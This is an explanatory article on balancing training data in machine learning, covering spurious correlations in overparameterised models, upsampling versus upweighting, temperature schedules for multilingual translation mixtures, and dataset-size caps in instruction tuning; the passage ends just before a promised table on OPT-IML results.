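*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in training that discarding training examples can fix. An overparameterised model is large enough to fit every training example perfectly. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label for most training examples but fails for a minority.

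The researchers used two image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the smallest group. In Waterbirds, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared in front of water, and waterbirds on land were the smallest group.

They upweighted the small groups so that every group counted equally, then varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error rose above 60%, although their average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model that fitted the training data perfectly had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%.

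Next, they discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models now did better on the worst group as well as on average. On CelebA, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, 10 points below that of the best upweighted network, and almost the same average error (11.1% against 11.3%). But a large network trained on all the data without weights had an average error of only 4.6%, although it got more than half of the worst group wrong.

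Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to training's tendency to find solutions with small parameters. A large model can fit its training data in many ways, and each example it memorises makes its parameters larger, so training tends towards solutions that memorise fewer examples.

Suppose a dataset has 2,700 majority and 300 minority pictures of birds. The background indicates the right label for every majority picture and the wrong one for every minority picture. The bird's shape is harder to read and indicates the right label 80% of the time in both groups. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 300 pictures, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 600. Relying on the background therefore requires less memorisation, but it fails on new minority pictures.

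If the developer discards 2,400 majority pictures, 300 remain in each group. A model that relies on the background still has to memorise 300, but one that relies on shape has to memorise only 120, so relying on shape now requires less memorisation.

Upweighting does not change this count. When a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, training on the usual loss moves it towards the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. That boundary depends on which examples are in the training set, not on their weights. This would explain why weights of up to 256:1 had no clear effect on Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog classifiers.

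The researchers prove a version of this account for a linear model that can use added noise features to memorise training examples. With at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, and a spurious feature much less noisy than the correct one, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds with high probability. In a similar case with unlimited data and no noise features, an upweighted model's worst-group error is below one quarter. Imbalance also mattered in their simulations, where large models did better on the worst group than any small one when the groups were equal in size.

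The proof assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the correct one. The researchers note that a model might also rely on the spurious feature because the correct one is more complex, a case their account does not cover. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes another mechanism, in which noise from majority examples outweighs what a linear classifier learns about the minority. In that analysis, some modified loss functions still work in large models, so discarding examples is not the only remedy.

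### When discarding stops helping

The case for discarding data is weaker if the model is kept from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty on large parameters made upweighting work much better in large models but raised their average error. On CelebA, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

Stopping training early can also help, because weights affect how fast a model learns even when they don't affect the solution it eventually reaches. In the simplified model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make all distinctions between classes emerge at about the same speed. A class with a hundredth of the examples would get 10 times the weight per example, rather than 100 times. Each class's total weight is then proportional to the square root of its size, as in temperature sampling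 with T = 2.

Without such weights, the minority can need much more training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports experiments on image classifiers with 100,000 to 25 million parameters, in which performance on the minority group consistently reached a given level much later than overall performance. Larger models shortened the delay but did not remove it.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a common case in which the model cannot fit everything. Developers often take a trained network and retrain only its last layer on a limited set of examples. Let π₊ be the minority's fraction of those examples, π₋ the majority's, and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. For bell-shaped data and a squared loss, the weight on minority examples that gives both classes the same error is

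ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ)

The usual weight on minority examples is π₋/π₊, which makes the classes count equally. With a 20% minority and δ = 0.2, this weight would be 4, but the formula gives 7. When the class centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the equations imply an error of about 5.5% on each class with a weight of 7, and 9.1% after discarding majority examples until the classes are the same size. Discarding does worse here because it leaves fewer examples for the same number of parameters.

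The formula works only if δ is less than 2π₊. Above that, no weight can equalise the two errors. Weighting loses its advantage over discarding as the number of examples grows relative to the size of the layer. In tests on real photographs, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that the best weight rose as the number of examples fell.

How much discarding helps also depends on how different the groups are. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number. The two groups have the same kinds of inputs, but each has its own linear rule for the output. The angle between the rules measures how much the groups disagree, from 0°, where the rules agree completely, to 180°, where they give opposite answers to every input.

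When the majority made up 80% of examples, discarding some of them lowered the minority's error most if the angle between the two groups' rules was large. If the angle was small, discarding barely helped, and in highly overparameterised models it did slightly worse than using all the data. When the rules were opposite, discarding also helped more as the imbalance grew. Training on all the data when the groups disagree produces a compromise close to the majority's rule, and discarding moves it towards the minority's. If the groups agree, no such correction is needed, and discarding only leaves the model with less data.

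Maity and colleagues also found that larger models trained without reweighting usually do no worse on the minority than smaller ones, which seems to conflict with the results of Sagawa's team. But in a classification version of their problem, larger models did do worse on the minority when the angle was above 90°. The effect of model size therefore depends on the problem, as does the case for discarding data.

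### What repeating adds

Repeating minority examples keeps all the majority data but adds no new information about the minority. Xia and Klusowski prove a two-part upper bound on the excess risk of this method. The first part is the error of a method trained on equally balanced data. The second depends only on the number of distinct minority examples, so copying each example 100 times instead of 10 does not reduce it.

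They obtain a similar guarantee for discarding, with a sample size that depends on how many majority examples remain. Repeating removes no data, so it should do at least as well as discarding when training can use the examples that discarding would remove. In the overparameterised models that Sagawa's team studied, training could not use them.

Some developers create new minority examples instead of repeating old ones. SMOTE, a popular method, does this by perturbing real examples. The bound for SMOTE has a third part, proportional to N₁^(−1/d), where N₁ is the number of minority examples and d is the number of measurements per example. With 1,000 examples, this factor is 0.5 for 10 measurements and 0.93 for 100, so with many measurements it hardly shrinks as data grows. These are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that SMOTE does worse, but plain repetition also did better in the researchers'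 experiments.

Neither bound covers gradient training over many passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses this case for linear regression and finds that the value of repeated data depends on the size of the dataset as well as the number of passes, and that larger datasets can be repeated more. This suggests repeating the larger datasets more, whereas temperature sampling repeats the smallest ones most.

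### Why upsampling gives steadier gradients than upweighting

Li and colleagues measure the extra noise from upweighting by the variance of the gradients, or how much they differ from batch to batch. Suppose a group has 1% of the data and the developer wants it to count for half. Under upweighting, the program draws the group's examples 1% of the time and multiplies their loss by 50. A batch of 100 contains one of them on average, but none 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Under upsampling, a batch contains about 50 of the group's examples, each with a weight of 1.

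The average gradient is the same, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 × 1. The average squared gradient, or second moment, is not. If a typical example from the group has a squared gradient of G, then each draw contributes on average

- 0.01 × 50² × G = 25G under upweighting
- 0.5 × 1² × G = 0.5G under upsampling

The group's second moment is therefore 50 times as large under upweighting. In general, if dataset i has proportional share pᵢ, desired share wᵢ and average squared gradient Gᵢ, the total second moment is Σ (wᵢ²/pᵢ) × Gᵢ for upweighting and Σ wᵢ × Gᵢ for upsampling. Both methods have the same average gradient, so the difference between these totals equals the difference in variance.

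Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that every dataset has the same G, in which case upweighting can never have the lower total. In the example, its total is about 25G, compared with G for the other method. Real datasets may have gradients of different sizes, which could reverse the order, but in this example the majority's squared gradients would have to be more than 99 times as large as the minority's.

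The researchers tested the prediction by training a model to translate English into Czech, using 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, using 600,000. The gradient's size varied more between batches with upweighting (variance 2.25) than with upsampling (0.62). Upsampling also reduced the loss faster, especially at high temperatures, though both methods reached the same loss after enough training.

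Steadier gradients do not always produce a better final model. Upsampling also made the model more likely to overfit Romanian, so the researchers proposed Cooldown, a schedule that lowers the temperature partway through training. Larger batches narrow the gap in gradient variance between upsampling and upweighting. In a batch of 10,000, a group with 1% of the data appears about 100 times, so a batch rarely lacks examples to upweight.

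### From two groups to mixtures of many datasets

Most of these results concern classifiers with two groups, both present in training and testing. A language model learns from many datasets, seldom fits them perfectly, and may be tested on tasks it wasn't trained on. Whether discarding English text will help a model follow an unfamiliar instruction depends on what the model can transfer from the remaining text, so we cannot predict it from a theorem about the worst group.

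Recent theory comes closer to mixtures. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses a simplified linear model that sees each example once. Besides the limits set by model size, dataset i's loss includes a term of the form

Aᵢ × (D × hᵢ)^(−aᵢ)

where D is the number of training examples, hᵢ is the dataset's share, and Aᵢ and aᵢ are constants. Only examples drawn from dataset i reduce this term. If aᵢ is 0.5, cutting the share from 10% to 1% makes the term about 3.2 times as large, unless the budget rises tenfold. But the analysis assumes that the rarer skills in each dataset do not overlap, which excludes much of the transfer that makes large datasets useful.

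Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their regression model, every dataset follows the same rule, but the datasets differ in their inputs and noise. Each input has many features, and some vary a lot while others vary very little. A dataset provides more information about a feature if it has more examples, less noise, or more variation in that feature, and this information adds up across datasets.

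For example, suppose the variance of feature k is 1/k³ in a target dataset with 1,000 examples and 1/k² in an auxiliary dataset with 100,000. If the noise is equal, the information about feature 10 is proportional to 1 from the target data and 1,000 from the auxiliary data. Discarding auxiliary examples until the datasets are the same size would cut the auxiliary figure to 10. In this setting, balancing the datasets this way removes most of what the model could learn about the target's rarer features.

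Wu and colleagues prove that mixing datasets can improve the scaling exponent, so that error falls faster as data grows than it would with either dataset alone. This happens only for certain combinations of dataset sizes and feature variances. They observed the same pattern in language models, where suitable mixtures reduced the loss on target text faster than training on either source alone. But in their theory all the datasets share one rule, so contradictory answers can't interfere, and the test data comes from the same datasets as the training data.

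## Translation experiments with fixed and changing shares

Much of the experimental evidence on mixture weights comes from machine translation. In a multilingual translation model, each language pair is a task with a known number of sentence pairs and its own test set. Every task has the same format, so a researcher can change one pair's share without changing the rest of the set-up. A model trained on a single pair provides a baseline for telling transfer from interference. The amount of public data also varies enormously between language pairs. The collection used in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2023) has 51.8 million sentence pairs for English and Czech but only 156,000 for English and Gujarati.

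### Temperature and model size

Many later translation projects used T = 5 because of a comparison by Arivazhagan and colleagues. They trained their 102-language model at T = 1, T = 5 and T = 100, the last of which gives the languages nearly equal shares. They tested on the same sentences in every language, so that no language would score higher because its test set was easier.

For translation out of English, T = 5 kept nearly all the benefit of equal shares for small languages and hurt the large ones less. The 25 smallest languages averaged 12.75 BLEU, only 0.12 below the model with equal shares, and the 25 largest regained more than half of what they had lost under equal shares. The 52 languages in between scored 15.11 at T = 1, 16.91 at T = 5 and 16.84 at T = 100. Separate models for each language still did better on the large and middle groups. For translation into English, the T = 5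 model beat separate models by 5.3 points on the smallest languages and trailed them by 3.8 on the largest.

Three temperatures at one model size cannot show whether T = 5 suits other models. Shaham and colleagues therefore varied the model as well, from 11 million to 704 million parameters. They measured interference on a language pair as

I = (loss of single-pair model − loss of multilingual model) / loss of single-pair model

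If the single-pair model has a loss of 2.0 and the multilingual model has a loss of 2.2, I is −10%. A negative value means interference, and a positive value means transfer.

Two likely causes of interference, the choice of partner language and the number of languages, had little effect. The researchers paired English-Spanish with an equal amount of French, Czech, Russian or Chinese data. With all 15.2 million Spanish pairs and a model of 176 million parameters, each partner lowered the Spanish loss by 1% or 2%. The choice of partner mattered more when they cut the Spanish data to 118,000 pairs, but even then Chinese lowered the loss by 35%, compared with 42% for French. Using 1, 4 or 14 other languages, with the same total amount of other data, also made little difference when Spanish had all its data.

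Model size mattered much more. When Spanish supplied 15 million of 75 million training pairs, models with 11 million and 44 million parameters suffered severe interference. A model with 176 million parameters had none, and one with 704 million did clearly better on Spanish than a model of the same size trained only on Spanish. Even when Spanish supplied only 3.8 million pairs, about 3% of the data, the largest model's loss was over 10% lower than that of a model trained only on Spanish.

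Interference also depended on the size of the model relative to its data. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs behaved much like the 44-million-parameter model with a quarter as many pairs. This fits the idea that datasets compete for a model's limited capacity.

The best temperature also changed with model size. In the two smaller models, raising T from 1 to 4 usually helped small languages and hurt large ones. The two larger models got worse at T = 3 and above, and T = 1 or T = 2 was often better than T = 5 for both small and large languages. This is probably because larger models memorise small datasets more easily, so extra repetition harms them sooner.

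This may be consistent with the earlier result. Arivazhagan's team had 25 billion sentence pairs and a model of about 375 million parameters, or roughly 67 pairs per parameter. Shaham's team had about 17 pairs per parameter in their smallest model and 0.3 in their largest. By this rough measure, the 102-language model was small for its data, and Shaham's results predict a conflict between large and small languages in such models.

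The conflict also appears in more recent language models. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, raising T from 1.43 to 3.33 improved predictions of low-resource text but raised perplexity on one high-resource language from 7.47 to 8.42. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages and decided not to upsample the low-resource ones.

### Trade-off curves

A single score for each mixture can hide such conflicts, so researchers often plot the loss on one task against the loss on another. One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The models that no other dominates form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Moving along this curve improves one task but worsens another. A better training method would shift the curve toward lower loss.

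Researchers can only plot the models they have trained, so a new method may seem to beat the curve because the fixed shares in the comparison were poorly chosen.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, asked whether fixed weights are enough to reach the best trade-offs. They are if every task's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because each point on the trade-off curve then minimises some weighted sum of the losses. In that case, no algorithm can beat well-chosen weights after training has converged.

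Neural networks have no such guarantee. Suppose the only achievable models have these losses:

| Model | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| R | 3 | 1 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the curve. But Q never has the lowest weighted average of the two losses. Its average is always 2.2, while for any weights at least one of P and R averages 2 or less. A developer who wanted Q could not get it by changing the shares.

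Specialised multi-task optimisers might find such models because they alter the gradients as well as the weights. One of them, PCGrad, compares the gradients of two tasks and, if they conflict, removes the part of one that points against the other. This takes extra computation at every step.

Xin and colleagues compared popular optimisers with a sweep over fixed weights. In translation experiments with two tasks, no optimiser improved on the curve from the sweep, whether both tasks were large or one was small. Shaham and colleagues point out that researchers often demonstrate such methods on fairly small models, and that a modest increase in model size would reduce the interference anyway. They also suspect that badly tuned temperatures caused some of the severe interference reported earlier.

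### Training on the large task first

Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) later found a simple way to improve on the curve, but only for mixtures with a small task. Their paper, *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, starts from a weakness of fixed shares. A model that trains on a large and a small dataset throughout may begin to overfit the small one long before it has finished learning the large one. Stopping early would protect the small task but leave the large one undertrained.

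Their main experiment used 40.9 million English-French sentence pairs and 0.61 million English-Romanian pairs, a ratio of 67 to 1. The procedure was:

1. Train on French alone for 400,000 steps.
2. Clear the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients and restart the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. It had decayed to zero by the end of the first phase.
3. Train on French and Romanian together for 50,000 steps.

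The experiments tested Romanian shares from 10% to 90% and five learning rates, both for staged training and for training with fixed shares. The staged models reached a lower loss on new Romanian sentences than any model with fixed shares, and they retained some of their French performance. They extended the trade-off curve between the two languages at its Romanian end.

The staged models also needed far less Romanian data. The best Romanian share was 50% with staged training and 40% with fixed shares. Each step used 1,024 sentence pairs, so the staged model went over the Romanian data about 42 times, while a model with a fixed 40% share would go over it about 300 times in 450,000 steps.

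Choi and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, a model that already translates into French starts the second phase with skills that carry over to Romanian. Second, a high share makes each Romanian example more useful. In the fixed-share runs, training loss fell faster for a given amount of Romanian data when the share was higher. Keeping the second phase short lets the developer use a high share with less overfitting.

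Every fixed-share model repeated the Romanian data more than the best staged model did. Even the lowest share, 10%, meant about 76 passes over the data. But lowering the share further would probably not have closed the gap in Romanian results, since a 40% share gave a better result than 10%.

Three comparisons help to rule out other explanations:

- **Restart:** The researchers trained with fixed shares, cleared the optimiser and restarted the learning rate, then continued with the same shares. This did not match the staged procedure, so the restart alone was not responsible.
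- **Dropout:** Staged models fitted the Romanian training sentences less closely, which suggested that the procedure might work by discouraging memorisation. Dropout does this directly, by switching off random parts of the network during training. Adding more of it to the fixed-share runs did not produce the same gain.
- **Romanian alone:** When the second phase contained only Romanian, the model forgot much of its French and also did worse on Romanian.

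The worse fit to the training sentences also explains why this result doesn't contradict the theory about fixed weights. That theory is about training loss, while the staged procedure improved translation of new sentences. When a model sees a small dataset dozens of times, fitting the training sentences more closely can make it translate new ones less well.

The procedure also worked for Hindi, which had 314,000 sentence pairs. The BLEU gain was larger than for Romanian, even though Romanian is more closely related to French. The procedure did not improve the trade-off for Chinese, which had 26 million pairs. How well the models did on Chinese and French depended on how much data they had seen in each language, and French data could not replace Chinese data.

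The largest test trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on mC4 text in five languages. English had about 16,700 times as much text as Gaelic, the smallest of them. For the fixed-share baseline, the researchers chose a temperature of T = 3.33, which had worked best for the small languages in smaller-scale trials. This raises Gaelic's share from about 0.006% to 3.7%. UniMax did no better on these five languages.

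The staged model trained on English first and then on all five languages at the same temperature. It did best on Gaelic, Gujarati and Swahili, and slightly better than the baselines on English. It did not do better on Hindi, which had about 20 times as much text as Gujarati. Restarting the learning rate partway through fixed-share training also helped, though less.

In a smaller model trained for 500,000 steps in total, a longer first phase on English alone improved translation for the three smallest languages but worsened it for Hindi and English. Hindi had enough text to benefit from the training time it lost. English worsened temporarily after the restart, and the shorter second phase left it less time to recover.

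### Raising the temperature during training

A developer can raise the temperature gradually instead of switching abruptly from one task to many. Dua, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) call this temperature heating in *Tricks for Training Sparse Translation Models*. They designed it for sparse models, in which some layers contain several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

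The researchers noticed that a sparse model assigned experts to languages very early in training and rarely changed the assignment, so a small language could end up with experts that had learned little from related large languages. If training starts mostly on large languages, those languages spread across the experts. As the small languages' shares grow, the model can send their tokens to experts that have already learned something useful.

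The temperature for epoch e + 1 is

T = T₀ × √(1 + k × e / √C)

where T₀ is the starting temperature, C is the maximum number of epochs and k sets the speed of the increase. With T₀ = 1.5, k = 1 and C = 100, for instance, the temperature would rise from 1.5 to about 5.

The table compares fixed and rising temperatures for translation from English on two collections of 15 and 50 languages. The scores are average BLEU, and the last column shows how much sooner the model with a rising temperature reached a set perplexity.

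| Languages and model | Small languages, fixed T | Small languages, rising T | Large languages, fixed T | Large languages, rising T | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, dense | 12.7 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 45% |
| 15, sparse | 12.9 | 13.0 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 45% |
| 50, dense | 10.7 | 10.5 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 71% |
| 50, sparse | 8.7 | 9.3 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 32% |

Heating saved a lot of time, but its effect on quality was small and did not always favour the small languages. Dense models have no experts, so early specialisation cannot explain why they also learned faster. Both runs started at T = 1.5, so the heated run differed in having a higher average temperature as well as a changing one. A fixed temperature of 2 or 3 might have produced some of the same benefit.

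Schedules that raise T are still in use. *mmBERT* (2025), which describes a multilingual model for analysing text, raises T from 1.43 to 2 and then 3.33, and adds smaller languages in stages. The developers wanted to avoid repeating scarce text many times, and expected the model to learn new languages faster once it had a strong base in others.

### Lowering it instead

Li and colleagues propose the reverse schedule, Cooldown, which uses T = 5 for the first half of training and T = 1 for the second. The high temperature helps the model learn small languages quickly, and the low one then limits repetition and lets the model catch up on the large languages.

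They tested it on translation from English into nine languages, with between 76,000 and 1 million sentence pairs each, and on a language model for English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili. The BLEU columns below average the individual scores of the three languages with 1 million pairs and the four with fewer than 500,000. (The paper's own averages for the small languages are lower and do not match its individual scores.)

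| Training | Large languages, BLEU | Small languages, BLEU | English loss | Swahili loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 throughout | 28.3 | 33.3 | 2.67 | 4.09 |
| T = 5 throughout | 26.6 | 35.9 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Large languages first | 26.7 | 35.8 | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| Cooldown | 28.0 | 36.1 | 2.75 | 2.94 |

Cooldown nearly matched proportional sampling on large languages and sampling at T = 5 on small ones. It also beat the researchers' version of Choi's procedure, mainly on the large languages in the translation test and on Swahili in the language modeling test.

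A more direct test held the temperatures constant and changed only their order. The researchers trained a model to translate English into Chinese, with 55 million pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. One run spent 15,000 steps at T = 5 and then 15,000 at T = 1, and the other did the opposite. Romanian's share was about 29% in one half and 1% in the other, so both runs drew roughly the same number of Romanian examples. The falling temperature gave faster learning and a better final result on Romanian, at little cost to Chinese. (A heading in the paper states the opposite, but the text and the plotted losses agree that falling was better.)

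Lowering the temperature in many small steps worked less well than a single drop. Two such schedules gave English losses of 3.17 and 3.31, higher than the 3.02 from keeping shares nearly equal throughout, so a low English share cannot fully explain the high losses. The paper also reports two different English losses for Cooldown, 2.75 and 2.59, so small differences between these language-model results deserve little weight.

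### Can both orders be right?

Choi's procedure leaves the small task until the end of training, while Cooldown concentrates it at the beginning. Both avoid giving a small dataset a large share for the whole run. Each group found its own order better, possibly because their set-ups differed.

The learning rate is probably the most important factor. Choi and colleagues found that a model learns a new task extremely slowly if the learning rate has already decayed, so they restarted it. In preliminary trials, they also changed the shares gradually without a restart, but by the time the small task had a large share, the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from it. A slower decay solved that problem but made the model worse overall.

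Li and colleagues list a single decaying learning-rate schedule for their translation runs. With it, the average learning rate in the second half of a 30,000-step run is about a third lower than in the first. The run with a rising temperature therefore used most of its Romanian examples when each one had less effect. Their version of Choi's procedure may have had the same problem, since their settings do not include a restart.

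Training length also differed. Choi's models trained for 450,000 steps, long enough for overfitting on Romanian to become the main problem with fixed shares. In a run of 30,000 steps, learning Romanian quickly may matter more than avoiding repetition at the end. Another reason for temperature heating is the early assignment of experts, which does not apply to the dense models that Choi's and Li's teams used.

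These differences could reconcile the results, but none of the experiments tests that directly. Such a test would use both orders, each with and without a restart, and the same number of Romanian examples in all four runs.

### Language order in larger models

A later experiment found little benefit from any order. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 3 billion parameters at EPFL, a Swiss university, and introduced the languages in four ways:

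| Order | First quarter of training | Second quarter | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | All languages | All languages | All languages |
| English first | English | All languages | All languages |
| English, then three more | English | English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian | All languages |
| Four large languages first | English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian | All languages | All languages |

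The models learned at different speeds but ended with similar average losses on the non-English languages. Whenever new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily and then recovered. English ended with a lower loss when it came first, but the researchers attribute this to the larger amount of English in those runs. They conclude that order affects how the models learn rather than the final multilingual result.

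The missing restart is unlikely to explain the difference from Choi's result. In these models, the learning rate stayed at its maximum until the final fifth of training, and the last languages were added at the halfway point.

Data size is a more plausible explanation. Choi's procedure helps when a model with fixed shares overfits a small dataset, but it did not improve the trade-off between French and Chinese. Foroutan and colleagues do not report overfitting in the run that used all languages from the start. If most of their languages had enough text for the length of training, Choi's results would lead us to expect little gain. A weighted average over many languages could also hide an improvement in a few of the smallest.

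The early training may still have helped, despite the similar losses. In the third schedule, most languages were absent for the first half of the run. If the second half used the same shares as the all-at-once run, those languages reached a similar loss with about half as much of their own data, while English improved. But a fixed mixture with more English might have done the same, since non-English loss in the paper's other experiments stayed fairly stable until English exceeded about 40% of the data. Separating the effect of order from that of quantity would require a fixed-share run with the same total amount of each language.

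### From two tasks to hundreds

Researchers can make such comparisons properly with two tasks because there are few mixtures to try. If shares change in steps of one percentage point, two tasks allow 99 mixtures in which both appear, while five tasks allow about 3.8 million. With many datasets, they therefore usually vary only the temperature, which tests only mixtures along a single line through the space of possible mixtures.

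In Choi's Romanian experiment, the staged procedure beat every fixed share on a grid that covered most of the range. In the five-language experiment, it beat one well-tuned temperature, but another set of fixed shares might have matched the staged procedure.

A single switch from large to small tasks is also harder to time with hundreds of datasets. French and Romanian differ so much in size that the order is obvious. In a larger pool, many datasets are of intermediate size, as Hindi was in the five-language test, and the best time to introduce one may be too late for another. Choi and colleagues used only one large task in the first phase, so their experiments do not show how to choose several tasks for that phase.

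There is some evidence that findings about interference in small pools also apply to larger ones. When Shaham and colleagues kept the total amount of competing data fixed, 14 other languages interfered with Spanish about as much as one did. Arivazhagan and colleagues found that translation got worse as they went from 10 languages to 25, 50 and 102 without enlarging the model. But they did not hold the total fixed, so each new language also reduced the shares of the others and gave the model more to fit. Shaham's experiments stopped at 15 languages and about 190 million sentence pairs, and the researchers leave open how large a model would have to be to avoid interference with billions of pairs.

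Adding languages also improved translation between languages that the models had seen paired only with English. Arivazhagan and colleagues tested six such pairs, and their 102-language model beat their 10-language model on five. Scores rose from 36.3 to 50.3 BLEU for Belarusian to Russian and from 9.0 to 20.0 for Yiddish to German, but fell from 15.1 to 11.8 for French to Chinese.

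## Fine-tuning on many tasks and testing on unseen ones

Most translation experiments test a model on the language pairs in its training mixture. Developers of general-purpose language models usually pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, fine-tune it on dozens or even thousands of smaller tasks, and hope it will also handle tasks that aren't in any of those datasets.

A cap on dataset size can help with a held-out task only by changing what the model learns from the other tasks. If a few large datasets fill the batches, the model may learn patterns that suit only those datasets, such as a particular answer format. Spreading the batches across many tasks favours skills that the tasks share, such as following a written instruction. This argument is plausible, but few experiments test it directly.

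### T5's comparison of mixing rules

The best-known comparison of caps tests models only on tasks in their training mixture. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) trained T5 models with 220 million parameters for 786,432 steps each on a mixture of unlabelled web text and labelled tasks. In the table below, GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several tests of language understanding, and the last column shows BLEU scores.

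| Mixing rule | GLUE | SuperGLUE | English-French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76.13 | 63.37 | 34.31 |
| K = 65,536 (2¹⁶) | 80.45 | 69.95 | 34.99 |
| K = 131,072 (2¹⁷) | 81.56 | 67.91 | 35.00 |
| K = 262,144 (2¹⁸) | 81.67 | 67.94 | 35.19 |
| K = 524,288 (2¹⁹) | 81.42 | 67.30 | 36.30 |
| K = 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 80.80 | 67.38 | 36.93 |
| K = 2,097,152 (2²¹) | 79.83 | 65.10 | 37.22 |
| T = 2 | 81.90 | 69.92 | 36.72 |
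| T = 4 | 80.56 | 69.54 | 35.82 |
| T = 8 | 77.21 | 66.07 | 35.35 |
| No mixture: pretrain, then fine-tune on each task | 83.28 | 71.36 | 39.82 |

The best cap depends on the task. SuperGLUE did best with the smallest cap, GLUE with one four times as large, and a question-answering task with a cap of about a million examples. English-French translation improved every time the cap rose, because its dataset is larger than all the caps, so a higher cap gave it a larger share of the mixture. English-German followed the same pattern. A temperature of 2 was a better compromise than any single cap. It gave the best GLUE score of all the mixtures and almost matched the best SuperGLUE score, while English-French lost only half a point compared with the highest cap.

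Equal sampling was the worst rule for all three. Raffel and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted the small tasks, seen too little of the large ones, or seen too little unlabelled text. The last possibility complicates the comparison because web text was one of the capped datasets, so changing K also changed how much unlabelled text the model read. The scores are also slightly inflated, since the researchers could pick a different saved version of the model for each task, which a developer releasing a single model can't do.

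In a further experiment that came closer to testing unseen tasks, the researchers left one task out of the mixture, trained the model with a cap of K = 524,288, and then fine-tuned it on the missing task. The SuperGLUE score was 71.68, compared with 71.03 when the mixture included it, and the English-French score was 39.79, compared with 39.80. The GLUE score fell by about a point. Leaving a task out therefore did little harm, but the model still trained on that task afterwards, and the experiment used only one cap.

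Leaving out the web text hurt performance much more. After fine-tuning, GLUE fell from 83.11 to 79.93 and SuperGLUE from 71.03 to 65.36, though English-French translation improved slightly. The largest dataset in the pool was also the one most other tasks depended on. Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) found the same in *ExT5* when they mixed web text with 107 labelled tasks during pretraining. Their smaller models did best with two web examples for every labelled one, and much worse with no web text. A cap on such a dataset therefore has to leave it a substantial share of the mixture.

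### Caps in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on tasks described in words, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" Researchers then test the model on a task it has not trained on, giving it either the instruction alone (zero-shot) or the instruction and a few solved examples (few-shot).

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used this method to train FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. To test the model on one cluster, they trained a version without that cluster's datasets, and sometimes without closely related clusters. In zero-shot tests, FLAN beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

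To balance the datasets, FLAN's developers kept at most 30,000 examples of each, then capped dataset sizes at K = 3,000 when calculating each dataset's share of the training mix. Only the second limit affected the shares, because it was lower.

The datasets used to train T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, varied in size by two orders of magnitude. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes a rule that counts any dataset above 500,000 examples as 500,000 divided by its number of templates. A template is one way of wording the task, so ten templates can turn one example into ten prompts. Read literally, the rule counts a dataset with 600,000 examples and ten templates as 50,000, a tenth of the weight of a dataset with exactly 500,000. The developers probably listed each template's version of the data separately, so the ten versions together would count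 as 500,000.

Aribandi and colleagues capped each of their tasks at 300,000 examples to balance large and small datasets. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead discarded data in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, keeping no more than 6,500 examples of each of their 1,616 tasks.

These limits range from 3,000 to 500,000 examples, although the developers all set them for much the same reason. The models' success shows that developers can cap large datasets and still get good results on unseen tasks, but not that the caps helped.

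### A direct test of size caps

In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested the cap itself on unseen tasks. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps on a collection of about 2,000 tasks, and repeated the run with nine different caps. They evaluated each model on tasks from categories absent from training, new tasks from familiar categories, and tasks it had trained on.

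The table gives plain averages of their published zero-shot and five-shot scores, which combine accuracy with overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer.

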